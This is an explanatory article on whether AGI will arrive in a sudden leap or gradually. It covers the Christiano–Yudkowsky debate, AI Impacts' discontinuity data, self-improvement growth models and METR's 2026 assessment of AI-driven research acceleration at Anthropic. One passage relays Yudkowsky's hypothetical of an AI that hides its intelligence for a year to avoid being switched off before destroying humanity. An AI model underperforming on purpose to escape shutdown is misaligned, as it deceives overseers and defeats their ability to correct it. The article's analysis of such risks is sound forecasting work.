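# Fast or gradual progress toward AGI, and why each step is hard to judge in advance

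## What counts as a leap, and how judging before differs from judging after

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose name for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about how it will arrive. Some expect a leap, in which one system far more capable than its predecessors changes the world within a short time. Others expect a long run of modest improvements, with AGI as one point along it and no obvious day of arrival. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said in 2025 that it had moved from expecting a leap to expecting gradual progress. Part of the dispute is about AI itself. It also arises because people use "leap" for at least two different things, and because a step that astonished people at the time can look ordinary on a graph drawn years later.

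### AGI has no agreed test

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. Language models drafted most of the text of this RAND review, and RAND staff checked it. The definition in OpenAI's charter requires systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, but doesn't specify what counts as "most". Surveys of researchers often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues drew on psychology to score models on ten domains of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Other definitions require AI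 to do nearly all AI research, or to change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Forecast dates depend heavily on which milestone is chosen. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour.

Sarma and colleagues also separate three stages that people often treat as one. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then goes into widely used products, and then measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity, although software spreads much faster than electric motors did and the gap for AI may be shorter. One person can therefore call an advance sudden while another calls it gradual, and both can be right about the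 stage they have in mind. The same ambiguity contributes to current disputes over whether AGI is already here.

### Speed and departure from trend

How fast AI improves is a separate question from whether it departs from its past trend. Answering either requires a metric, which is a quantity used to track progress, such as a test score, speed or revenue. Progress on a metric is continuous if each new result is close to what you would predict from the past trend, however steep that trend is. A result far above the trend is a discontinuity.

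History has examples of all four combinations. World output now grows slowly and on trend, doubling about every 25 years according to Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Transistor density grew fast and on trend, doubling every year and a half or so for a long time. Economic growth in the fourth millennium BC was slow and off trend. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, growing less than a tenth of one percent a year, but it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand years, according to the rough estimates in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). The first nuclear weapons were fast and off trend, since no slightly weaker atomic bomb had come before them.

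AI Impacts, a group that researches the history and likely course of AI, has also supplied a way to measure the size of a jump. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the unit is years of past progress. For a trend that rises by a steady amount each year, the calculation is:

size in years = (new result − result the old trend predicted for that date) ÷ (yearly gain under the old trend)

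Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best chess rating had been rising by 50 points a year and a new program scored 250 points above the trend. The discontinuity would be five years of progress. In the Swedish Chess Computer Association's actual ratings of chess programs, AI Impacts finds a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years of progress at previous rates. If a trend grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation works on the logarithms of the results.

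The number depends on human judgement, which AI Impacts says it uses to decide how to extend the old trend. It depends just as much on the metric. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out, in a debate with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, broke the trend in Go performance with only a small amount of innovation over earlier AI techniques. AlphaGo was therefore a jump when measured by playing strength, but not when measured by new techniques.

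AI Impacts also excludes metrics that start from zero. The number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one on the first day of production, which is an infinite leap when measured in years of past progress, but an uninteresting one. The number of AGI systems will also go from zero to one. AI Impacts argues that if such a first mattered, some broader, older metric, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump too. That seems a reasonable working rule, though it assumes that somebody was tracking the broader metric.

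Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. AI Impacts does not strictly count it as a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. But if the growth rate rose quickly enough, people would still experience something much like one.

### What "slow takeoff" means

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. Some authors instead use the term for the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration: slow ones last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days.

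In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) instead used world output. He calls takeoff slow if output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expects the same pattern earlier, with, for example, an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. In a fast takeoff, by contrast, annual growth would jump from 3 percent to 3,000 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between.

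Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast by any ordinary standard. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year, nearly seven times the rate implied by a 25-year doubling. A reply under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how abrupt the change could be. If AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output also triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 percent of human output to 300 percent. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1 percent of human output. If human output stays flat, annual growth rises from a normal-looking 2 percent in the first year to roughly 7, 20, 50 and then 100 percent. Total output falls just short of doubling over the first four years, but a little growth in human output would make up the difference, so this passes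 Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

His test also measures speed less than its name suggests. It compares one doubling time with the ones before it, so it can detect abrupt acceleration even when growth is slow. When AI Impacts applied the same four-to-one ratio to all of economic history, the only breaches it found were the doubling from 4000 to 3000 BC and, less certainly, the one that took the six thousand years before it. Both would count as faster than a slow takeoff, even though the shorter one took a thousand years.

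Several writers have complained about the vocabulary. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that "slow" has come to mean "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time. Christiano says that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky calls that framing disingenuous, because it measures "sooner" from the date when superintelligence comes within reach, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually put that date later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares a continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is too steep to ski even though it is continuous at every millimetre.

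Tom Davidson, the researcher discussed in that second essay, measures takeoff from when AI could do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could do all of them. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gives about a 25 percent chance that this takes less than a year and a 50 percent chance that it takes less than three, assuming AGI comes by 2100. If he measures from 20 to 100 percent of AI research tasks instead, the same beliefs about the technology give about a 30 percent chance of less than three years.

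The speed of AI capabilities can also differ from the speed of their impact, and the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* define the two separately. Yudkowsky expects them to diverge widely. He argues that regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars work, so economic output may stay on its usual track while capabilities climb. In his main scenario, economic growth never reaches 30 percent, let alone 3,000, and stays near 5 percent until a sufficiently capable AI kills everyone. If that happened, a metric based on world output would give no warning.

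### One curve, judged at two times

Yudkowsky's broader reply to Christiano is that progress may look gradual in hindsight, when people know what to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time by the measures they cared about. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose "effective IQ" starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Researchers can measure this IQ only vaguely and indirectly.

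| Year | Ability | Gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 24.3 | 16.2 |
| 6 | 72.9 | 48.6 |
| 7 | 218.7 | 145.8 |

In the Astral Codex Ten scenario, during the year that takes the AI's IQ from about 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal reporting improvement on some benchmark. In the year that takes it from about 66 to 200, everything in society changes. (Alexander's figures are loose and do not fit a single tripling series exactly.) The AI's IQ triples in both years, but the last step contains two thirds of the whole rise and carries the AI past 100, the human average. This is a threshold effect, in which a quantity rises smoothly but its usefulness or danger changes abruptly when it passes a certain level. IQ scores rank people against each other, so a "tripled" IQ has no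 clear meaning, but the arithmetic would be the same for any quantity that grows this way.

The size of the discontinuity in the final year also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier values. Someone who had fitted steady tripling to the first seven values would have predicted 218.7 and found no discontinuity. Someone who expected the previous year's gain of 48.6 to repeat would have predicted 121.5 and found a jump of two years by the AI Impacts formula. Someone who used the average gain over the six earlier years, about 12.1, would have predicted 85 and found a jump of eleven years, which is above the ten-year mark beyond which AI Impacts considers discontinuities rare. Nobody would make the last mistake with seven clean numbers, but it would be easy to make with a handful of noisy benchmarks that each cover part of the range.

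A prospective judgement of a step is made before its results are known, and a retrospective judgement is made afterwards. Someone judging Alexander's AI retrospectively has the whole table. Someone judging it prospectively, say in year 5, doesn't yet have the metric in the "Ability" column. They have only a collection of test scores, some rising and some flat, and can't be sure which of them tracks what will matter.

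Even if the judge in year 5 had the right column, they would not know at what level society changes. That level could be 100, which is two years away, or 1,000, which is four years away, and a developer who prepares for 1,000 will be unprepared if the change comes at 100. Yudkowsky made this point about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. He wrote that people may one day look back and say it foreshadowed everything, but that it was not transforming society because it was "not over the social-transformation threshold". He expects to find such precursors in any history, however sudden the event. For example, about an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, there was a pile that was almost critical.

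If someone can always find a smooth curve afterwards, finding one is weak evidence that progress was gradual in a way that would have helped anyone at the time. But the claim that the important curve will be recognisable only afterwards is also very hard to test. The fair way to judge either side is to have people name their metrics and trend lines in advance.

The judge in year 5 also doesn't know the outcome, and later results can change how we describe a step that has already happened. A chess programmer looking at the new record in 2007 could see that it was well above the old trend line. But only the ratings of the following years could show whether it was a single jump, after which the old rate would resume, or the start of a steeper trend.

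## Theoretical arguments for a leap and for gradual arrival

The case for gradual arrival begins with how inventions usually develop. If engineers can build something very useful this year, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse version last year, and it would usually still have been worth having. Christiano expects AI to follow this pattern, with weaker systems doing part of the job, earning money and attracting attention before any system can transform the world. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander condenses the scattered exchanges between Christiano and Yudkowsky into a single argument and adds historical evidence for Christiano's side, such as a graph of British output that rises smoothly through the Industrial Revolution.

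Competition helps explain the pattern. AI developers earn more when they make useful systems, so if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, one of them will make it. Few large, easy improvements should therefore remain unused at any given moment. A leap would require everyone to overlook one until the last moment. Christiano did not think this argument was conclusive, and at the time of the debate he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

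Yudkowsky had argued the other side since 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson compared AI to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which inventions built on one another and industrialisation did not happen on a particular day. Yudkowsky expected the main change to take between a few hours and a few years. In a gradual takeoff, people could test systems slightly below human level and governments would have time to respond, but many companies and states would share influence and none would be in control. In a sudden takeoff, researchers would have to develop their safety methods beforehand, without trial and error, but whoever built the first system could decide how to use those methods.

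Yudkowsky denies that every useful invention has a slightly worse but still useful predecessor. He argues that the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly at all, rather than giving a failed one four times the wingspan, and he says much the same of the atomic bomb. He thinks the first transformative AI will appear when someone discovers how to make machines truly intelligent, and that giving GPT-3 more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) will not be enough. GPT-3's successors have since become far more capable through both greater scale and new training methods, so each side can cite them as evidence.

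He also argues that observers could see a sudden leap even if an AI's ability rises smoothly. Suppose an AI with an IQ of 200 wants to destroy humanity, needs an IQ of 800 to build the weapon, and doubles its IQ every six months. Its best plan is to act less intelligent than it is for a year so that people don't switch it off. Observers would see a year of disappointing progress and then a catastrophe.

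### The chimpanzee and the human

Yudkowsky's best-known example comes from evolution. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase made little difference to what the animal could do, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Perhaps most such increases will likewise bring modest improvements, but one will produce an AI that can take over the world.

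The roughly seven million years between humans and their common ancestor with chimpanzees included many intermediate steps. *Homo erectus*, for example, probably had language but not mathematics, and spread over most of the Old World. Alexander matches the 500 million years since the Cambrian period to the decades since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where he starts the history of AI. On that scale, seven million years correspond to about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably could not double world output, so going from there to human level in a year would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Alexander calls the comparison forced, and there is no reason to think that AI and evolution progress at proportional rates.

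Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for technology. The problems a chimpanzee faces have little to do with science or passing on culture, so evolution could go millions of years without making a simple change that would have made chimpanzees much better at either. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to have a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because it had ignored an obvious source of profit for years. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so by this argument they would probably not leave such easy improvements unmade.

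AI Impacts makes the same objection and predicts that, if someone did optimise for the things humans are good at, it should be possible to make humanlike agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were only somewhat worse than humans. It also doubts that individual intelligence explains the human jump. Language let people share innovations across a whole population, and that may have mattered more than what any one brain could do. If more hardware, like a larger brain, gives outsized gains, developers should be using enormous amounts of it well before AGI, unless the opportunity to do so appears suddenly.

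Yudkowsky answers by pointing to the generality of human intelligence. Building the first nuclear plant required physics, chemistry, metallurgy and heat engineering, none of which our ancestors needed. Natural selection never trained any animal separately in each. Human brains evolved for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, and they turned out to be general enough to do all the rest with no further change in the brain. On his account, past some point, skill in a few domains became the ability to learn almost any domain. He accepts that AI developers aim at generality in a way evolution did not, and that the curve should therefore look somewhat different. But he doesn't think it follows that the world will first get an AI with 95 percent of the depth, 80 percent of the domains and 10 percent of the impact.

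The two disagree about how much partial generality is worth. If an AI that can do most of a job is worth most of a worker, revenue and influence will rise along with ability, and people will notice. If nearly all the value comes with the last few tasks, a smooth rise in ability can end in a sudden change in usefulness. Alexander concluded that the chimpanzee analogy deserves little weight. That seems right, since nobody was rewarding chimpanzees for partial progress toward an engineer's abilities.

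Other analogies are no more helpful. Yudkowsky cites Bitcoin, because no system a year earlier had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano cites chess programs, ships and computers, all of which improved step by step. Alexander parodies the exchange by arguing that AI will be slow like a turtle because it has a metal case, and fast like a tiger because it is dangerous. By 2013, Yudkowsky had concluded that the available comparisons contradict each other and that people should reason about how AI would work.

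### One missing idea, or many uneven skills

If intelligence rests on one simple idea, researchers might find it in a single step, and that step could be enormous. AI Impacts lists several reasons people give for thinking there is such an idea. One is that evolution arrived at human intelligence relatively quickly. Some people also think that the thinking needed to play Go is nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. Others suspect that deep learning, the method behind current AI, already is the idea and needs only hardware and adjustment. If so, the remaining progress depends on accumulating hardware, and people would ordinarily expect that progress to be continuous.

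AI Impacts judges this "one algorithm" argument weak. People have invented many simple things, and large discontinuities are rare, so simple inventions must rarely cause them. Claiming that intelligence is much simpler than past inventions would require a strong reason, and AI Impacts knows of none. It would change its mind if such a reason appeared and if very simple innovations also proved to tend to cause jumps, which historians could check.

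A leap could also happen without a breakthrough. To replace a person, a machine has to be good enough at every part of the job. By the time it reaches the minimum on its weakest skill, it may be far better than people at the others. For example, self-driving cars that are safe enough for every road might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when they become common. Applied to AGI, the same reasoning implies that the first system to match people at everything would already be superhuman at most things.

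AI Impacts objects that one kind of process often replaces another, so if the argument were right, large jumps would be common, and they are not. The argument also assumes that the machine replaces the person all at once. People can usually use a new technology alongside human workers long before it can do the whole job, even if the combination is inefficient. The bicycle detector, for example, could go into ordinary cars first.

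AI Impacts is also not persuaded by the argument that software is easy to copy. A developer with one AGI could soon run a vast number of copies, but each copy would normally replace a slightly worse program that also ran in vast numbers, so copying only amplifies a jump that has already happened. AI Impacts finds none of the arguments it reviewed convincing enough to put the chance of a large jump above the very low rate for technology in general, though it considers the question open. That conclusion depends heavily on how rare large jumps have been historically.

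### A loop that accelerates without a break

With human researchers, chip makers doubled transistor density about every year and a half. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if the researchers' minds ran a million times faster, fitting a year of thought into 31 seconds. It would be odd to expect the next doubling to take another year and a half, because the old rate depended on how much thought went into the problem, and AI could change that amount. This is recursive self-improvement, and Alexander thinks it is what Yudkowsky would most like to argue about.

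Christiano agrees that powerful AI will help develop better AI and that there will be runaway growth. He argues that this does not make arrival sudden, because AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it.

A small model makes the disagreement easier to see. Let A be the ability of the best AI, and suppose that AI does all the research. Each time A doubles, the amount of research done per month is multiplied by 2^λ. But ideas also get harder to find, so each further one percent of improvement takes 2^β times as much research as it did before the doubling. The percentage growth of A per month is then:

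growth rate of A = constant × A^λ ÷ A^β = constant × A^(λ−β)

The ratio r = λ/β determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. If r is above 1, research grows faster than the difficulty, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r equals 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

Suppose λ = 1, so that twice the ability means twice the research, and the first doubling of ability takes 12 months. With r = 2, β is 0.5. Each doubling then makes problems 1.41 times as hard, but research doubles, so progress becomes 1.41 times as fast. The first three doublings take 12, 8.5 and 6 months. With r = 0.5, β is 2. Each doubling makes problems four times as hard, so the pace halves and the first three doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months.

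In the runaway case, the growth rate rises smoothly, without a jump at any point. With r = 2, the first doubling of ability takes 12 months, the tenth is complete after slightly less than 40 months, and the eleventh takes about 11 days. The formula gives infinite ability just before month 41, though a real system would reach some physical limit first. As with Alexander's tripling IQ, the size of the surprise depends on which trend line the observer uses. Someone who expected the second doubling to take 12 months, like the first, would see it finish 3.5 months early. If they then expected the third to take 8.5 months, as the second did, it would finish only 2.5 months early. Someone who kept to the original 12-month trend would find AI 6.7 years ahead of it at the tenth doubling.

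AI Impacts replies that positive feedback loops are common, and that hardly any run fast or long enough to take over. It says the argument could be strong if quantitative models suggested very fast growth. Economists have since worked on such models. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, announced an article in which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a new paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. In the small model, it is strong enough when r is above 1.

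Perhaps the main reason to think r might be low is that researchers, human or artificial, need computing power to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If the supply of computers stays fixed, doubling the research labour makes progress only 1.46 times as fast. In the growth model, λ would fall from 1 to 0.55. With β still at 0.5, r would drop from 2 to 1.1, and the acceleration would almost disappear.

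| Doubling of ability | r = 2 (λ = 1, β = 0.5) | r = 1.1 (λ = 0.55, β = 0.5) | r = 0.5 (λ = 1, β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 | 11.6 | 24 |
| Third | 6.0 | 11.2 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 10.8 | 96 |

With r = 1.1, the formula still reaches infinity, but in 29 years instead of three and a half. If β were 0.6 instead of 0.5, r would be below 1 and there would be no runaway. In a stricter form of the compute objection, extra labour cannot make up for missing computers at all. More AI researchers would then add nothing once the computers were fully occupied, and the loop would stall until more chips were available. However, AI might design experiments that need less computing, and revenue from AI can pay for more computing.

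### How strong the loop was by late 2026

The mediocre self-improver that Christiano expected now exists. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude does. According to Globaia, which charts AI progress, Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task and rated Claude's share each month from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). Claude "leads" a task when it takes a high-level request, does most of the work and leaves a person to approve the result. The share of work that Claude led was 1 percent in March 2026, then 3, 12, 14 and 22 percent in the following months, and 26 percent in August. No part of the work was fully automated.

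Claude produced the ratings itself, which is a worry. Anthropic found that Claude's ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59 percent of the time and came within one level 97 percent of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35 percent of the time, so Claude seems to have been no worse than people at rating the tasks.

The index records who does the work, but a company could hand AI a quarter of its work without moving any faster if people still did the slow parts. The research group Epoch AI has mapped 62 tasks in frontier laboratories. Its provisional ratings suggest that the slow parts are choosing what to work on, deciding what to release and allocating computing power, which people still do, while AI already leads in writing code, generating training data and launching training runs. This fits AI Impacts' reply about uneven skills, since AI has entered the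 work by helping with the particular tasks it does well.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' productivity does not double the pace of progress. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stayed fixed.

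METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November, went further than any of this. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw training and computing data and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

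*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public measurement behind this judgement compares how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. METR plotted the scores of released and unreleased models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Globaia gives the slopes as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic reported somewhat smaller speed-ups, of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus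 5.5 and then 1.7 times for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

Infobae reports several of METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. When METR added other companies' models to the data, the ratio fell to 1.4. That lower figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, or it may be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models to these benchmarks. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research-related abilities of publicly available models were becoming harder to measure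 as they improved.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, with AI's share growing afterwards. Staff said the gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

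The staff's own estimates are much higher. Users of the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Greenblatt's formula would convert that into nearly four times the pace of progress even with no extra computing, about double what METR found. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering the informal polls, and one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had been just as wary in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticized the sample size and question framing in a survey of model use.

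Tadepalli doubts the 80 percent for another reason. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute produces progress too. Once he allows for it, AI's share falls below 50 percent. Greenblatt's exponents give a similar result. If research compute grew in step with AI's contribution to labour, labour would account for 55 percent of METR's 80, or 44 percent of the total. This doesn't contradict METR on training compute, because compute for experiments is a separate input from compute for the final model. Separating labour from research compute matters for the strength of the loop, even if one credits AI with causing the extra purchases, because a company has to pay for chips and wait for them to arrive.

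*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) raises a more radical doubt. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained at large scale to work through problems step by step. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two, which does not mean the frontier as a whole sped up twice. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup should not be explained by the same improvement in training.

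METR's figure of 1.4 for the combined data is consistent with this reading, and so is its view that other causes were important in late 2025. Its evidence against the reading is internal evidence about the months since then, most of which is not public. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was "hard to say exactly how much". He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

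The dispute extended to models that Anthropic had already assessed in its August risk report, which covered its models as of 15 July. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from those models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Even people with the internal data could disagree months later about whether a step had been important.

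### Waiting for experiments

Even if the loop does run away in software, an AI trying to change the physical world might still have to learn how it works, and many experiments take a fixed time however clever the experimenter is. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) makes this argument against a takeoff lasting minutes to weeks. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, lists four conditions that such a takeoff must meet. A superintelligent agent must exist, already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, quickly turn that knowledge into control over the world, and then quickly misuse that control. If getting the knowledge requires slow experiments, the second condition fails.

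Luuk tests the idea with a simulation in which an agent chooses which hypothesis to test next. Some hypotheses lead to progress and many lead nowhere. An agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis outright; otherwise it picks at random. If a share p of the hypotheses is productive, and two agents have intelligence h (higher) and l (lower), the better agent finds its next success sooner by this factor:

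speed-up = (h + (1 − h) × p) ÷ (l + (1 − l) × p)

With h = 0.9, l = 0.1 and one productive hypothesis in ten, the factor is 4.8. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the factor rises towards its upper limit of h ÷ l, which is 9 here. In the simulations with these two agents, it ranged from 1.8 to 8.9.

The time each test takes matters more. Luuk made a physical test last 100 times as long as a digital one. An agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to make all the possible progress in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Requiring permission for certain steps also slowed the cleverer agent most, because it spent so little time on anything else. In the digital setting, ten such checkpoints cut its advantage over the ordinary agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

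The ceiling of 9 follows from the two intelligence levels Luuk chose. When he set the weaker agent's level at 0.009, the ceiling was 100 and the measured speed-up was 55. More importantly, intelligence in this simulation affects only which test comes next. Real scientists can also design quicker tests, run many at once, replace some with calculation, or learn more from a failure, and a superintelligent scientist could presumably do all of this better. Even so, some physical processes can't be sped up, which seems a good reason to doubt that a takeoff dependent on new physical technology could happen in days.

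Luuk uses "slow" to mean months to years, so a six-month takeoff would count as slow. He also grants that purely digital work allows much faster trial and error, and that a capable system could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure without inventing anything. Most research on AI software is digital, and its experiments are delayed by computing time rather than by growing cell cultures, so the loop that METR studied falls largely within his exception.

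### Which assumptions hold for real systems

None of these arguments establishes the values of λ and β, on which the outcome depends in the growth model, and either could change over time. λ could rise if AI becomes good at choosing experiments as well as running them, or fall if computing power runs short. β could rise once researchers have used up the easier improvements. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in its view of the bottlenecks, which changed several times during the assessment.

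The doubling METR found does not determine r either. In a commentary that Globaia summarises, the writers Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman point out that a single change of slope could come from a useful tool that raises the pace of research once, or from a loop that raises it again with each gain in ability. They add that the jump might have come from a single larger training run. If so, and if the real speed-up is 1.2 to 1.5 times, they would expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027.

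The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has calculated how much the two readings differ. Taking METR's figures at face value, it estimates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If the present pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. In the group's own model of the loop, 2027 brings four to five years' worth, with some chance of much more. On Anthropic's index, a one-off gain would leave the slope near 29 points a year, while a strong loop would steepen it within months. This comparison assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as one near the bottom.

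## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

AI Impacts doubts that AGI will arrive in a leap, largely because it thinks large leaps are rare in technology. Between 2015 and 2020, its researchers tried to find out how rare they are. Grace (2020) summarised the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* and wrote that large leaps were more common than she had expected, though still not very common.

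### How the researchers looked for jumps

To find technologies that might have jumped ahead of their trends, the researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty on their website, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. This produced around ninety suggestions, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. For each suggestion they pursued, they looked for a metric that the technology should have improved and that had historical data. For the cotton gin, this was the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day. They skipped metrics that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because jumps in those are easy to find and uninformative. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas (Grace's post gives both 37 and 38 as the number of trends).

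At each new record, the researchers recalculated the trend from the earlier records. They assumed that progress had been growing by either a steady amount or a steady percentage each year, leaned towards the percentage when unsure, and generally didn't search for better-fitting curves. They kept the old trend after one surprising record and accepted that a faster one had begun only after two in a row. They also subtracted the years since the previous record from the years' worth of progress in the new one, so a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of catching up counts as no jump.

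In the last step, a researcher judged whether the trend before each jump was clear enough for the new record to be a real departure from it. AI Impacts calls the jumps that passed "robust". This check matters because even a small gain can count as many years of progress when the earlier trend is slow or patchy. The Washington Monument, finished in 1884, was only about 9 metres taller than the record Lincoln Cathedral had set in 1311, but heights had risen so slowly since prehistory that the formula makes it a jump of more than a century.

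The researchers found 63 events that put some trend at least ten years ahead. Ten of them produced robust jumps of more than a century, and five produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The other 48 departed from trends too unclear for anyone to say whether the departure was remarkable. The ten largest robust events, with sizes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), are these:

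| Event | Date | What jumped | Years of earlier progress gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
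| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons delivery across the Atlantic | about 500 |
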